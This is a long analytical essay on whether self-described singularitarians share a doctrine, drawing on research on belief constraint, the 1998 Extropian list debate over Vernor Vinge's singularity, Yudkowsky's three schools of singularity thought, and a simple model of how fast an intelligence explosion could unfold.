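A group can also be cohesive even if its members have no single belief in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that board games, card games and ball games seem to have no one feature that they all share. They resemble one another the way family members do, where some share a nose and others a way of walking.

*Family resemblance and the problem of universals* (Hommen, 2025) discusses a simple model that the philosopher Renford Bambrough devised in 1960. In it, there are five objects and five features, and each object lacks a different feature. Every feature therefore belongs to four of the five objects, but no object has all five features. The objects could be five churchgoers, and the features could be belief in God, the resurrection, miracles, heaven and hell. If one churchgoer doubts hell, another doubts miracles, and so on, then four of the five hold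 each belief but nobody holds them all.

Bambrough thought that overlapping features justify using one name for a set of objects, even if no feature is common to all of them. Singularitarians might be a family of this kind. But overlap is easy to find if the list of features is long enough, since almost any five people will agree on something. Calling a group a family is informative only if its members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders.

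Wittgenstein thought that some concepts, such as "cardinal number", have exact boundaries, while others, such as "game", do not. People have used "singularitarian" in both ways. Yudkowsky tried to give it an exact boundary, but others apply it loosely to anyone who seems similar enough to other singularitarians.

### What the definition already settles

If a group's name already implies a belief, a survey that finds members agreeing on it shows only that they understood the name. Definitions of "singularitarian" differ, so it is hard to say which beliefs the name implies. Suppose that 95% of a sample of singularitarians say that the singularity is desirable. Yudkowsky's definition includes that belief, so if respondents had his definition in mind, only the other 5% would be surprising. The agreement would be a finding about their views if they were instead using Plus's definition, which requires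 only belief in the concept.

Researchers can also create agreement by accident. If they decide that anyone who doubts the intelligence explosion isn't a real singularitarian, they will find unanimous agreement about it among the people who remain. They can avoid this by first settling who belongs to the group, for instance by finding out who uses the name for themselves, and then asking what those people believe.

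This method has a drawback, because some people who use a name don't know what usually goes with it. The political scientist Philip Converse came across a man who called himself a strong Socialist. He was a working man, and he knew that Socialists stood for the working man against the rich. But in an interview he strongly favored leaving things like electric power and housing to private business, and his answers on other issues had no connection with socialist doctrine either.

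### How well one belief predicts another

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called what was missing from this man's views "constraint". A set of beliefs has static constraint to the extent that knowing one of a person's beliefs lets us predict the others. It has dynamic constraint to the extent that changing one belief requires the person to adjust others to fit.

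Most constraint between beliefs comes from people learning "what goes with what", often without learning why, and very little comes from logic. Nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, tax less and improve its budget balance, yet Converse reported that Americans who favoured more welfare services were, if anything, keener than others on cutting taxes.

Outsiders can therefore misjudge which beliefs go together in a group. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, dressed plainly, held property in common and kept away from politics. A visitor who knew the Amish would have expected the Shakers to distrust machines too, but they prized labour-saving technology and built an early washing machine. It could be the same mistake to assume that everyone who expects superintelligence also welcomes it.

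To measure constraint, Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the public. He calculated how closely people's answers on different issues were related, with 0 meaning no connection. The average for domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. The average between party preference and views on issues was 0.39 among the candidates and 0.11 among the public. In interviews from 1960, about 37% of the public couldn't say what separated liberals from conservatives, and 17% gave an answer that Converse thought captured much of the distinction.

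He concluded that we learn a lot from a label only if two conditions hold: we know which beliefs usually go with it, and the people it describes hold those beliefs together.

Kinder and Kalmoe argue in *Neither Liberal nor Conservative* that Converse's conclusion applies nearly as well to Americans today. People still seem to know little about what the labels mean. In *Self-reported political ideology*, Yeung and Quek (2024) asked people whether each of four textbook statements described a liberal, a conservative or neither, and only 18% matched all four correctly. Some answers counted as wrong may only reflect a different use of the words, since scholars also disagree about the definitions.

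Yeung and Quek ran a more telling experiment. They asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, and found a correlation of 0.58 between the answers and party identification. Adding definitions of the two words barely changed the correlation, to 0.56, but keeping the definitions and removing the words "liberal" and "conservative" lowered it to 0.26. Much of the apparent link between party and ideology came from the labels.

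Mason (2018), in *Ideologues without Issues*, found only a modest correlation, about 0.33, between how strongly people identified as liberal or conservative and how consistent their views were on six issues. On a scale of those views from 0 (furthest left) to 1 (furthest right), self-described conservatives in one of two national samples averaged 0.37, left of centre, and liberals averaged 0.20. The conservatives were to the right of the liberals, but calling themselves conservative didn't mean they held conservative views on most of the issues.

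More recently, *A Political Spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2026) found a stronger link between labels and beliefs. In its survey of 508 Americans, where people placed themselves on the liberal-conservative scale accounted for about 61% of the variation in their average stance on ten policies, though their stances were more moderate than their labels suggested. This is compatible with Mason's result, because Mason measured how strongly people felt about a label, whereas the survey measured which way they leaned and how far. A label can be a poor guide to a person's view on any one issue even if it predicts their average view fairly well.

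Singularitarians are probably more like Converse's candidates than like his public. Few people inherit the name from their parents or hear it on the nightly news, and those who adopt it have usually read something about the subject. So we should expect their beliefs to be more constrained than the average voter's. But even among well-informed people, constraint may be shallow. Coppock and Green (2022) found no dynamic constraint in a sample of political elites, and suggested that elites may hold consistent positions partly because others chide them when they don't.

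Members of a group can also have highly constrained views and still disagree. The congressional candidates did, as members of two opposing parties. Singularitarians could likewise fall into two camps, each with its own consistent set of beliefs, and share no doctrine.

### Four claims that most members accept

Suppose a group has 100 members and a creed of four claims. For each claim, 80 members accept it and 20 reject it. How many accept the whole creed?

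The number of members who accept the whole creed can't be more than 80, because only 80 accept the first claim. It reaches 80 if the same 20 members reject all four claims.

If a group has 100 members and each of four claims has 80 supporters, at least 20 members must accept all four. Each claim has 20 rejections, which makes 80 in total. If these all come from different people, 80 members each reject one claim and the remaining 20 accept all four.

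If the claims are independent, so that knowing a member's view of one doesn't help us predict their view of another, we multiply the shares. This gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, so about 41 members accept all four claims.

| How the rejections fall | Accept all four | Accept exactly three | Correlation between any two claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 members reject everything | 80 | 0 | 1 |
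| Independently | About 41 | About 41 | 0 |
| No member rejects more than one claim | 20 | 80 | −0.25 |

A survey that asked about each claim separately and published only the four totals would show 80% of members accepting each claim in all three cases. In the last case, only 20% accept the whole creed, but a reader might easily conclude from the totals that 80% do. If those members voted on the claims one at a time, all four would pass with 80% support, even though most members reject at least one.

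Constraint determines where a real group falls between these limits. If people who accept one claim tend to accept the others, the number will usually be above 41. It can also be below 41, because holding some beliefs makes people less likely to hold others. For example, a person who thinks the singularity is bound to happen may see less need to work for it.

The more claims a creed has, the smaller the share of members who accept all of it can be. If 80% of members accept each of five claims, there may be no one who accepts all five, as in the church of five. With nine claims, the same number as Yudkowsky's principles, only about 13% would accept all of them if 80% accepted each one independently of the others. Even with four claims, a majority is certain to accept the whole creed only if more than 87.5% of members accept each claim.

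A group's members may differ a great deal from outsiders even if they do not share a creed. If half of comparable outsiders accept each of the four claims, independently, then about 6% of them accept all four. A member would be more than six times as likely to accept all four, although most members would not. Membership would be useful evidence about a person's beliefs, but it would be wrong to say that the group's members share the creed.

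### The tests for singularitarians

A shared doctrine is a set of claims that nearly all members of a group accept together, and that sets them apart from comparable outsiders. We can test whether singularitarians have one by checking whether they agree about four things. The same people would have to agree about all four, since a different majority on each would prove no more than the 80% figures did.

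1. They agree on meaning if nearly all of them have the same event in mind when they say "singularity". Two people who both expect a singularity by 2045 don't share a belief if one is thinking of a superintelligent machine and the other of rapid economic growth.
2. They agree on mechanism if nearly all of them expect the same process to cause the event, such as an AI that improves itself faster and faster. Since the name doesn't require belief in an intelligence explosion, wide agreement on it would be a real discovery.
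3. They agree on timing if their dates fall close together, and closer than those of other people who follow AI. We have to decide in advance how close is close enough, because a range like "some time before 2100" would take in a great many outsiders.
4. They agree on value if nearly all of them think that people should try to bring the singularity about. Those who took the name in Yudkowsky's sense pass this test by definition, so the useful evidence comes from people who took it in some other sense. Among Yudkowsky's activists, the open question is whether they want the singularity as soon as possible or would accept a delay to make it safer.

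## What singularitarians mean by "the singularity"

In 1998 a group of transhumanists and invited critics spent several weeks discussing what event "singularity" referred to, but didn't agree.

Robin Hanson, an economist and regular on the Extropian email list, noticed that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one point for long. He thought people would make more progress by discussing the same version, and he chose Vernor Vinge's. In August, Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the list that he had asked for comments of up to 1,500 words each. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people, 13 commented, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wished debated the concept on the list.

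Hanson's 34 invitees, including himself, ranged well beyond the list's regulars. I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian were invited but didn't comment. Those who did included the science fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and the transhumanists Max More, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg. Not all the commentators were singularitarians, and several wrote mainly to criticise. Yudkowsky, who opened the Singularitarian mailing list the following April, is the clearest example of a commentator who called himself a singularitarian. The debate is therefore better evidence of how people around the singularitarians used the word "singularity" than of what singularitarians believed.

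### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom complained that different authors had used "the singularity" for different things, and that sometimes the same author had done so on different occasions. He separated three claims:

- **Verticality:** technological progress becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** people create a superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody can know in advance what the world will be like afterwards.

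Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three were part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress soared, but the result was roughly what people had predicted, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought people would talk past one another until they settled it.

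One of the claims can be true without the others. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a very simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Machines eventually overtake people, so Superintelligence comes true even though progress never speeds up. Bostrom considered the opposite case, a world with mature nanotechnology but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by today's standards, but human designers would still need years to work out how to build complicated machines, so he didn't think there would be a singularity. Vinge agreed.

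Bostrom wanted to remove Unpredictability from the definition. A year earlier, when list member Dan Clemmensen defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, Bostrom had objected that this made it relative to the observer. If Bostrom could make any meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, he argued, there would be no singularity for him, even during an explosion of computing power. He suggested calling Clemmensen's concept "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosion.

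In his 1998 comment he added that Unpredictability is a much stronger claim than it looks. It means that we can't know anything about the world after the singularity, whereas most people would grant only that we know little about it. Anyone who really believed Unpredictability would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate the effect of anything they did. Clemmensen's own plan, which had this problem, was to bring the singularity about before anyone could design destructive nanotechnology. If Unpredictability is true, he couldn't know that the outcome would be better than the nanotechnology.

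Bostrom thought some predictions were possible. A superintelligence would probably colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent powers were competing, forecasters could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to make the world fit its values, and that it would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out what world each would lead to.

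This last argument assumes that people can reliably give a machine the values they intend, and Bostrom treated failure as the exception. But his case against Unpredictability doesn't depend on this assumption. He admitted that we might be unable to imagine what living in such a world would be like, but argued that we could still know a good deal about what would be in it.

### Peaks and horizons

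Broderick's comment reported another three-way division, which he got from Sandberg. In the Transcension, people become something more than human and completely unknowable. The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress, after speeding up for a long time, starts to slow down. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which we can't predict or understand much of what happens. Broderick pointed out that the Horizon resembles the Transcension only because of our ignorance, since the world beyond the Horizon may not be godlike even if it is hard to foresee.

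The Extropians defined the singularity as the Inflexion Point, the time at which technological progress is fastest. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, argues that a new technology such as agriculture allows a larger population, which puts more brains to work, so the next technology arrives sooner. Physical limits will eventually slow this process, it argues, so there must be some time at which progress is fastest. The Extropians called that time singular because it happens only once in human history.

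Sandberg gives a standard equation for growth of this kind:

X′ = r(K − X)X

Here X is what people know so far, K is everything they could ever know, and r is a constant. Knowledge grows slowly at first because X is small, and slowly at the end because little remains to discover. It grows fastest when X is half of K. This happens whether or not anyone builds a machine smarter than a person, so someone could believe in the Extropian FAQ's singularity and reject everything Vinge said about superhuman intelligence.

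The FAQ also described Vinge's singularity as the time horizon beyond which we can no longer say anything useful about the future, and added that one would expect this horizon to recede as we move towards it. Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, on Sandberg's website, likewise gives two meanings, after the warning "There is no clear definition".

Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of his three versions. It is so overwhelming that people stop thinking about it, and many feel helpless because they see it as inevitable.

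Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, no longer expected a single point where development would speed up infinitely or break off. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on who is looking, can be reached at many places, and keeps moving. In his view, most people could already no longer follow how civilisation was developing, so for them the singularity had arrived. He was also suspicious of extrapolation, having once calculated with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

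Mike Lorrey took the idea of a horizon further on the list. He argued that people see further ahead as they become more intelligent, so the singularity will always be in the future. Damien Sullivan argued that it might already have happened. He wrote that companies are already superintelligences because they make things, such as the Boeing 747, that no one person can fully understand.

The question of when the singularity would come would have drawn three answers: about 2035 from the FAQ, never from Lorrey, and perhaps already under way from Sullivan. One person could consistently accept all three, because they are about different things. Similar dates can also refer to different things. Vinge's dates, between 2005 and 2030, are close to the FAQ's, but Vinge was dating the arrival of superhuman intelligence, while the FAQ defined the singularity as the time of fastest progress.

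Peter McCluskey, who helped write the FAQ's definition, proposed changing the name to "the transcendence" or "the transcension" because he thought the mathematical associations of "singularity" encouraged people to expect a sudden, total break. Vinge liked "the transcendence", and agreed that the greatest weakness of his own word was that it suggested something becomes infinite, which he had never meant. But Sandberg was already using "Transcension" for only one of the three versions, so the new name might have caused the same confusion as the old one.

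### The goldfish

Vinge compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because it assumes that minds stand on a single ladder of intelligence, and that no creature can understand another that is far enough above it. In his view, goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to understand anything abstract, not because they are too many rungs below us.

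Hanson argued that theories of language and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, from much more restricted ones. He placed humans and posthumans among the general systems and goldfish among the restricted ones. Some very stupid computer programs are also general, since they can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. One person can handle only so much complexity, but groups of people already run systems that no member could run alone.

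Hanson therefore expected our view of the future to fade into fog, as it always has, and saw no sign of Vinge's "opaque wall". He also pointed out that Vinge didn't act as though he believed in the wall, since he admitted that he liked to think about what came after it. Hanson wrote that the word "unknowable" was doing harm because many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

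Hal Finney, the programmer, doubted that even the example of insects supported Vinge's case. A butterfly has no idea what a human being is, but it has a crude model of the world in which large animals are things to avoid, and that model works on people. Similarly, we might understand almost nothing of a posthuman's mental life and still predict the few aspects of its behaviour that matter to us.

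Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and noted that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. We can also use physics and computer science to predict some things that no mind will be able to do, however intelligent. These very probably include faster-than-light signalling and copying an unknown quantum state. He conceded that such limits were arguably less interesting than the future of society, which is hard to predict even now.

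Nielsen also split Vinge's concept into three hypotheses, though not the same three as Bostrom. One was that AIs would dominate every area in which humans care about being dominant. Nielsen considered this highly questionable, because intelligent beings may not want what we want. People and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, he wrote, and neither has displaced the other. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence that left people alone could still count as a singularity, but Nielsen didn't think it would be the event Vinge had described.

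### Vinge's reply

Vinge answered the commentators one by one and reduced his thesis to two statements:

1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality.
2. Superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

These claims are much weaker than Vinge's 1993 predictions. In the new version, superhuman intelligence is only plausible, and the world that follows is only harder to understand. It doesn't specify AI or how fast the change would be. He now described Verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

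He also made a partial concession on unknowability. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that, although his intuition still favoured the strong claim, he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. For example, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind but have extraordinarily good intuition, because other parts of the creature would be sorting through vast amounts of information outside its awareness.

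Vinge still preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He agreed that someone who became superhuman might see only a receding horizon, but he thought the change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. A person might not remain the same person through it. He compared it to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. In a sense the child includes everything the embryo was, but "horizon" seemed to him too mild a word for what happens in between.

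Hanson replied on 7 September that he could hardly object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable". He expected most thoughtful people to accept that, if our descendants survive for another billion years and keep improving their technology, they may well create superhuman AIs and a world that we would find very difficult to envision. But Vinge seemed to expect the AIs within a few decades and the strange new world within a few years after that, and Hanson wanted to know why.

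Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection works through trials in the real world, which are slow. Humans can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought progress would speed up again once computers could run such tests faster than brains can.

Hanson took this to mean that progress goes faster when processors do, and he didn't think history supported it. Progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. In the twentieth century, processors became vastly faster, but the growth rate of the world economy hardly changed. Finney answered that there might not yet be enough computing power to make a difference, and that if it kept growing, it would exceed the total power of human brains within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, computing power would double only about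 every two years at its current growth rate, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

On 16 September Vinge sent the list a ranking of scenarios from most to least probable, though he gave no percentages and called betting on the scenarios "really foolish".

| Rank | Scenario | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very hard takeoff | Superhuman intelligence emerges very suddenly from computer systems with many small, distributed parts |
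| 2 | No singularity | People never find a better method than software engineering and can't manage the complexity of large systems |
| 3 (tied) | Intelligence amplification | People become superhuman by working closely with computers |
| 3 (tied) | "Metaman" | Humanity and its machines merge into a kind of global organism, probably gently |

Vinge had explained the second scenario in his reply to More. In it, the effectiveness of software could rise only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, so each doubling of the hardware would improve the software by the same fixed amount. Decades of exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do, and attempts to build anything more ambitious would keep failing. Vinge called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He didn't claim it was true, but he thought that if there had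 been no singularity by 2050, analysts would say something like it had been obvious all along.

Vinge, who had made the word famous, therefore thought it more likely that there would be no singularity than that intelligence amplification would produce one, though in 1993 he had thought amplification much easier than pure AI. This was consistent with his treating the singularity as one scenario among several. A person could share all his views about the singularity without being confident that it would happen.

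### Hanson's verdict

Hanson had concluded by 11 September that the discussion wasn't working. "Lots of people see big fast change coming", he wrote, but few seemed to agree on what it was or why they expected it. Discussions broke up into lists of possibilities, and no view got enough critical attention for anyone to make progress on it. He had tried to fix this by asking everyone to discuss Vinge's concept, but many preferred their own.

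Yudkowsky answered the same day that he didn't see the problem. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate without a specific model whose assumptions others could challenge, such as a design for an AI that improves itself. He knew of no better way to show that the concept was sound than to derive a singularity from a set of reasonable assumptions.

Hanson objected that this made it a debate about Yudkowsky's singularity. In a second message that day, Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was treating the singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, while he himself meant a real event that happens to a civilisation, and Vinge was "the person who noticed it". "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity", he wrote. If the singularity came about through changes to human brains, his detailed account of a self-improving AI would turn out to be irrelevant, but he would still have been talking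 about the same event.

Yudkowsky's reply answers Hanson's complaint that people gave different reasons for expecting the change, but not his complaint that they disagreed about what the change was. Yudkowsky was right that people can disagree about an event and still be discussing the same one, as two doctors do when they blame an epidemic on different germs. But the doctors can point to the patients to show which epidemic they mean. The singularity can only be identified by describing it, and the descriptions on the list didn't match.

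In practice Yudkowsky relied on a description too. He defended his version as an example of Vinge's because it included unknowability, greater-than-human intelligence and changes in the basic rules, and he added positive feedback as a fourth feature. In his original comment for Hanson he had gone further and written that runaway positive feedback "defines the Singularity". In *Singularity Analysis*, a longer response to the other commentators, Yudkowsky (1998) also wrote that if an AI's self-improvement doesn't at least carry it unimaginably far beyond human intelligence, the event is an Inflexion Point and not a Singularity Point. By this standard, the peak that the Extropian FAQ called the singularity might not be one.

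After Vinge sent his ranking, Hanson conceded, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention, but it now seemed to him that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would then come, but Hanson now saw these as separate from the concept.

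Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody of the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In it, each expert understands the singularity in terms of his own profession. Vinge, a mathematician, sees models breaking down, while Hanson, an economist, sees another revolution at a rapid but knowable pace. Yudkowsky included himself, as someone who loved intelligence and therefore exalted the singularity above everything else.

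### Yudkowsky's three schools

Nine years later, Yudkowsky no longer thought the differences were harmless. In September 2007, on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he divided discussions of the singularity into three schools of thought and complained that people kept mashing them together into "Singularity paste". Each school has a core claim and a strong claim.

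| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
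| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before | We would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | If technology can make minds significantly smarter than the smartest humans, those minds can make still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, so intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

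The strong claim of Intelligence Explosion depends on whether each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, the same threshold as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, the process dies out after about ten improvements in total. If it is 1.1, each round is larger than the last and the process continues until something stops it. The core claim is only that there is a feedback loop, so it is compatible with either average.

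The Extropian FAQ's Inflection Point is the time of fastest progress, and the FAQ argued from population growth and physical limits that there would be such a time. Yudkowsky dismissed the Inflection Point as a definition with no argument behind it, which was a little unfair. But he also asked what made that time interesting, or what followed from it, and the FAQ's definition doesn't answer that.

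### Do the core claims support one another?

According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support each other, while the three strong claims "tend to contradict each other". He gave one example of a contradiction but didn't go through each pair of claims.

Of the core claims, Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion fit together best. Intelligence Explosion depends on technology being able to make minds significantly smarter than ours, and Event Horizon asserts that it soon will. Intelligence Explosion's feedback loop also makes it more likely that the future will differ in kind, because minds that keep improving will end up further from ours than minds that improve once.

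Accelerating Change also supports Event Horizon. If technology is speeding up, AI and brain-computer interfaces should arrive sooner than we would guess from the past twenty years. Event Horizon gives much less support to Accelerating Change, because a forecast of smarter minds is not evidence that change has been speeding up since ancient times.

Accelerating Change and Intelligence Explosion are less closely linked than they look. A feedback loop in intelligence would certainly make change accelerate. But if the FAQ's explanation is right, past acceleration isn't strong evidence for such a loop, because technology produced more brains rather than better ones. That history doesn't show whether a smarter mind would be good at designing an even smarter one.

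So the core claims are compatible, and Yudkowsky was broadly right that they support each other, but none implies another. For example, someone could think that progress is accelerating but that the brain is too complicated for anyone to improve on this century, and so accept only Accelerating Change.

### Do the strong claims conflict?

As an example of a contradiction, Yudkowsky described someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending the current version of Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This person contradicts Event Horizon by trying to outguess superhuman minds. They also contradict Intelligence Explosion, because progress should be much faster once those minds take over the research.

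The example shows a conflict between Accelerating Change and Event Horizon only because its forecast continues past the arrival of AI. Someone can use smooth curves to predict when superhuman AI will arrive and still refuse to predict anything after that. Vinge did much the same in 1993, when he based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware.

Accelerating Change and Intelligence Explosion can also both be true until AI arrives. Afterwards they give very different answers. In an illustration that Yudkowsky used in the 1990s, computers as capable as humans take over the job of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years:

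2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

At the old rate, computers would be four times as fast after four years, whereas in the illustration their speed has no limit. Yudkowsky didn't consider the illustration a realistic forecast, but it shows why the two strong claims conflict. They conflict more over the rate of progress than over its smoothness, since he said only that an intelligence explosion wouldn't *necessarily* follow a smooth exponential path.

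Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion conflict most directly, although Yudkowsky didn't spell this out. According to Event Horizon, the future is absolutely unpredictable once a smarter-than-human mind exists. The strong claim of Intelligence Explosion is that, in this same period, intelligence will rise very rapidly and become orders of magnitude greater than ours. If we take "absolutely" literally, nobody can consistently hold both views.

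But the argument for Event Horizon doesn't justify the word "absolutely". Yudkowsky's illustration was the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves we can't predict unless we play as well as it does. A weak player who can't predict its moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, we might be unable to predict what a superintelligence would do, but still be able to predict that it would be very capable and arrive quickly. If Event Horizon is only the claim that we can't predict a superintelligence's particular actions, there is no contradiction.

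| Pair of schools | Core claims | Strong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change and Event Horizon | Support, mostly in one direction | Conflict only if the curves continue past superhuman AI |
| Accelerating Change and Intelligence Explosion | Some support | Conflict over the rate of progress after superhuman AI |
| Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion | Support in both directions | Conflict if "absolutely unpredictable" is literal |

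The schools are a good way to sort claims but sort people less reliably, because one person can combine modest versions of all three strong claims: smooth curves until superhuman AI arrives, an explosion when it does, and actions that we can't foresee afterwards. Vinge believed something close to this, though Yudkowsky listed him only under Event Horizon. Sandberg noted in his 2009 overview that Vinge's 1993 essay used "singularity" in several senses.

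### What the common word established

Sandberg's overview lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", some of which overlap. They include a crisis caused by growing complexity, a shift to new forms of organisation, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which few people, if any, consider plausible. Sandberg put Yudkowsky under "intelligence explosion" but Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute under "emergence of superintelligence". The Institute's website defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Machines that improved by the same amount every year would eventually meet that definition without any explosion. Yudkowsky and his colleagues may well have expected both events, but they didn't define the singularity in the same way.

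Yudkowsky's own definition also changed. In 1998 he defined the singularity by runaway feedback, but less than two years later *The Singularitarian Principles* treated that feedback as optional. By his own account, then, singularitarians didn't agree on what "the singularity" meant.

Hanson's 1998 commentators mostly accepted that someone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, and objected to unknowability instead. Vinge remarked that when he talked about the singularity elsewhere, people most often doubted that such a machine could be built. One of the commentators, More, had "no doubt" that human-level AI would come at some point. Hanson expected a wider variety of minds, including human minds moved into computers, to begin appearing within a century. Nielsen's comment is weaker evidence, because he assumed smarter-than-human machines only for the sake of argument.

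So people in these discussions were probably much more likely than Vinge's usual audiences to think human-level AI was possible. That belief isn't the same as expecting AI to improve itself explosively, which More and Hanson both doubted. It also doesn't distinguish singularitarians from other transhumanists, since most of the commentators who accepted human-level AI weren't known as singularitarians.

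Many later readers know the debate from *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology that More co-edited. Its chapter *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints comments by eight of the thirteen commentators, not including Yudkowsky.

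## Whether singularitarians agree on the intelligence explosion

Asking singularitarians whether they expect an intelligence explosion is too broad a question to show whether they agree about one. Good's argument leaves open how hard each new design would be, how long it would take to build, and who would own it. Two people could both answer yes while one expects an explosion lasting a few hours in a single laboratory and the other expects decades of rapid growth everywhere.

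### Five premises

The most dramatic version of the claim needs all of these premises:

1. Ability: machines become as good as people at designing AI.
2. Feedback: an AI that is a better designer makes the next improvement sooner.
3. Difficulty: improvements get harder to find, but the designers get better faster than the work gets harder.
4. Bottlenecks: nothing outside the design work, such as factories, experiments or laws, holds the process back.
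5. Lead: one project gets so far ahead that nobody else can catch up.

Someone who rejects only the lead premise can still expect an intelligence explosion, but one involving many companies and countries. It is also possible to expect AIs to take over AI research without causing an explosion, if one rejects the difficulty premise.

The ability premise is weaker than it may seem. In his 1998 comment for Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need not match a human in general to start the process, because "An acorn is not a tree." It only has to be good at improving itself.

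Even if 80% of singularitarians accepted each premise, independently of the others, only about a third would accept all five.

### The doubling model

Worley explained the intelligence explosion with a story much like Yudkowsky's illustration of computers that make computers faster. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next one in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

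That total depends on an assumption that is easy to miss: every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Suppose instead that each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. The second doubling then needs k times the work, but the AI is working twice as fast, so it takes 2 × k/2 years. The third takes 2 × (k/2)² years, and so on. If k is below 2, the times add up to a finite total:

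2 + 2(k/2) + 2(k/2)² + … = 2/(1 − k/2)

| k | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Length of the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No end: growth is exponential |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | No end: each doubling takes longer |
| 4 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | No end: speed rises by the same amount each year |

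The AI improves itself in every row of this table, but only the first three rows describe an intelligence explosion, in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. When k is 2, the extra work exactly cancels the extra speed, so the AI's speed keeps doubling every two years. When k is 4, its speed rises linearly.

The result is very sensitive to k when k is close to 2. At 1.9 the series ends after 40 years, and at 2 it never ends. Two people could therefore agree about almost everything and still disagree about whether there will be an explosion.

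Manufacturing delays also slow the growth. Suppose that each new processor takes three months to make, however fast the AI thinks. With k at 1, the first ten doublings, which make the AI about a thousand times faster, then take six and a half years instead of just under four. Each later doubling takes slightly more than three months, so the speed never becomes infinite. Any fixed delay has this effect, because n doublings must take at least n times as long as the delay.

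Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made this point in Hanson's 1998 discussion when he wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. He had glitches and power failures in mind. Benford was right about the mathematics, but the length of a delay matters more than whether there is one. A short delay still leaves growth that most people would find explosive. An AI that doubles its speed every three months becomes sixteen times faster each year. If the delay is two years, perhaps because each step needs a new factory, the AI never doubles faster than once every two years.

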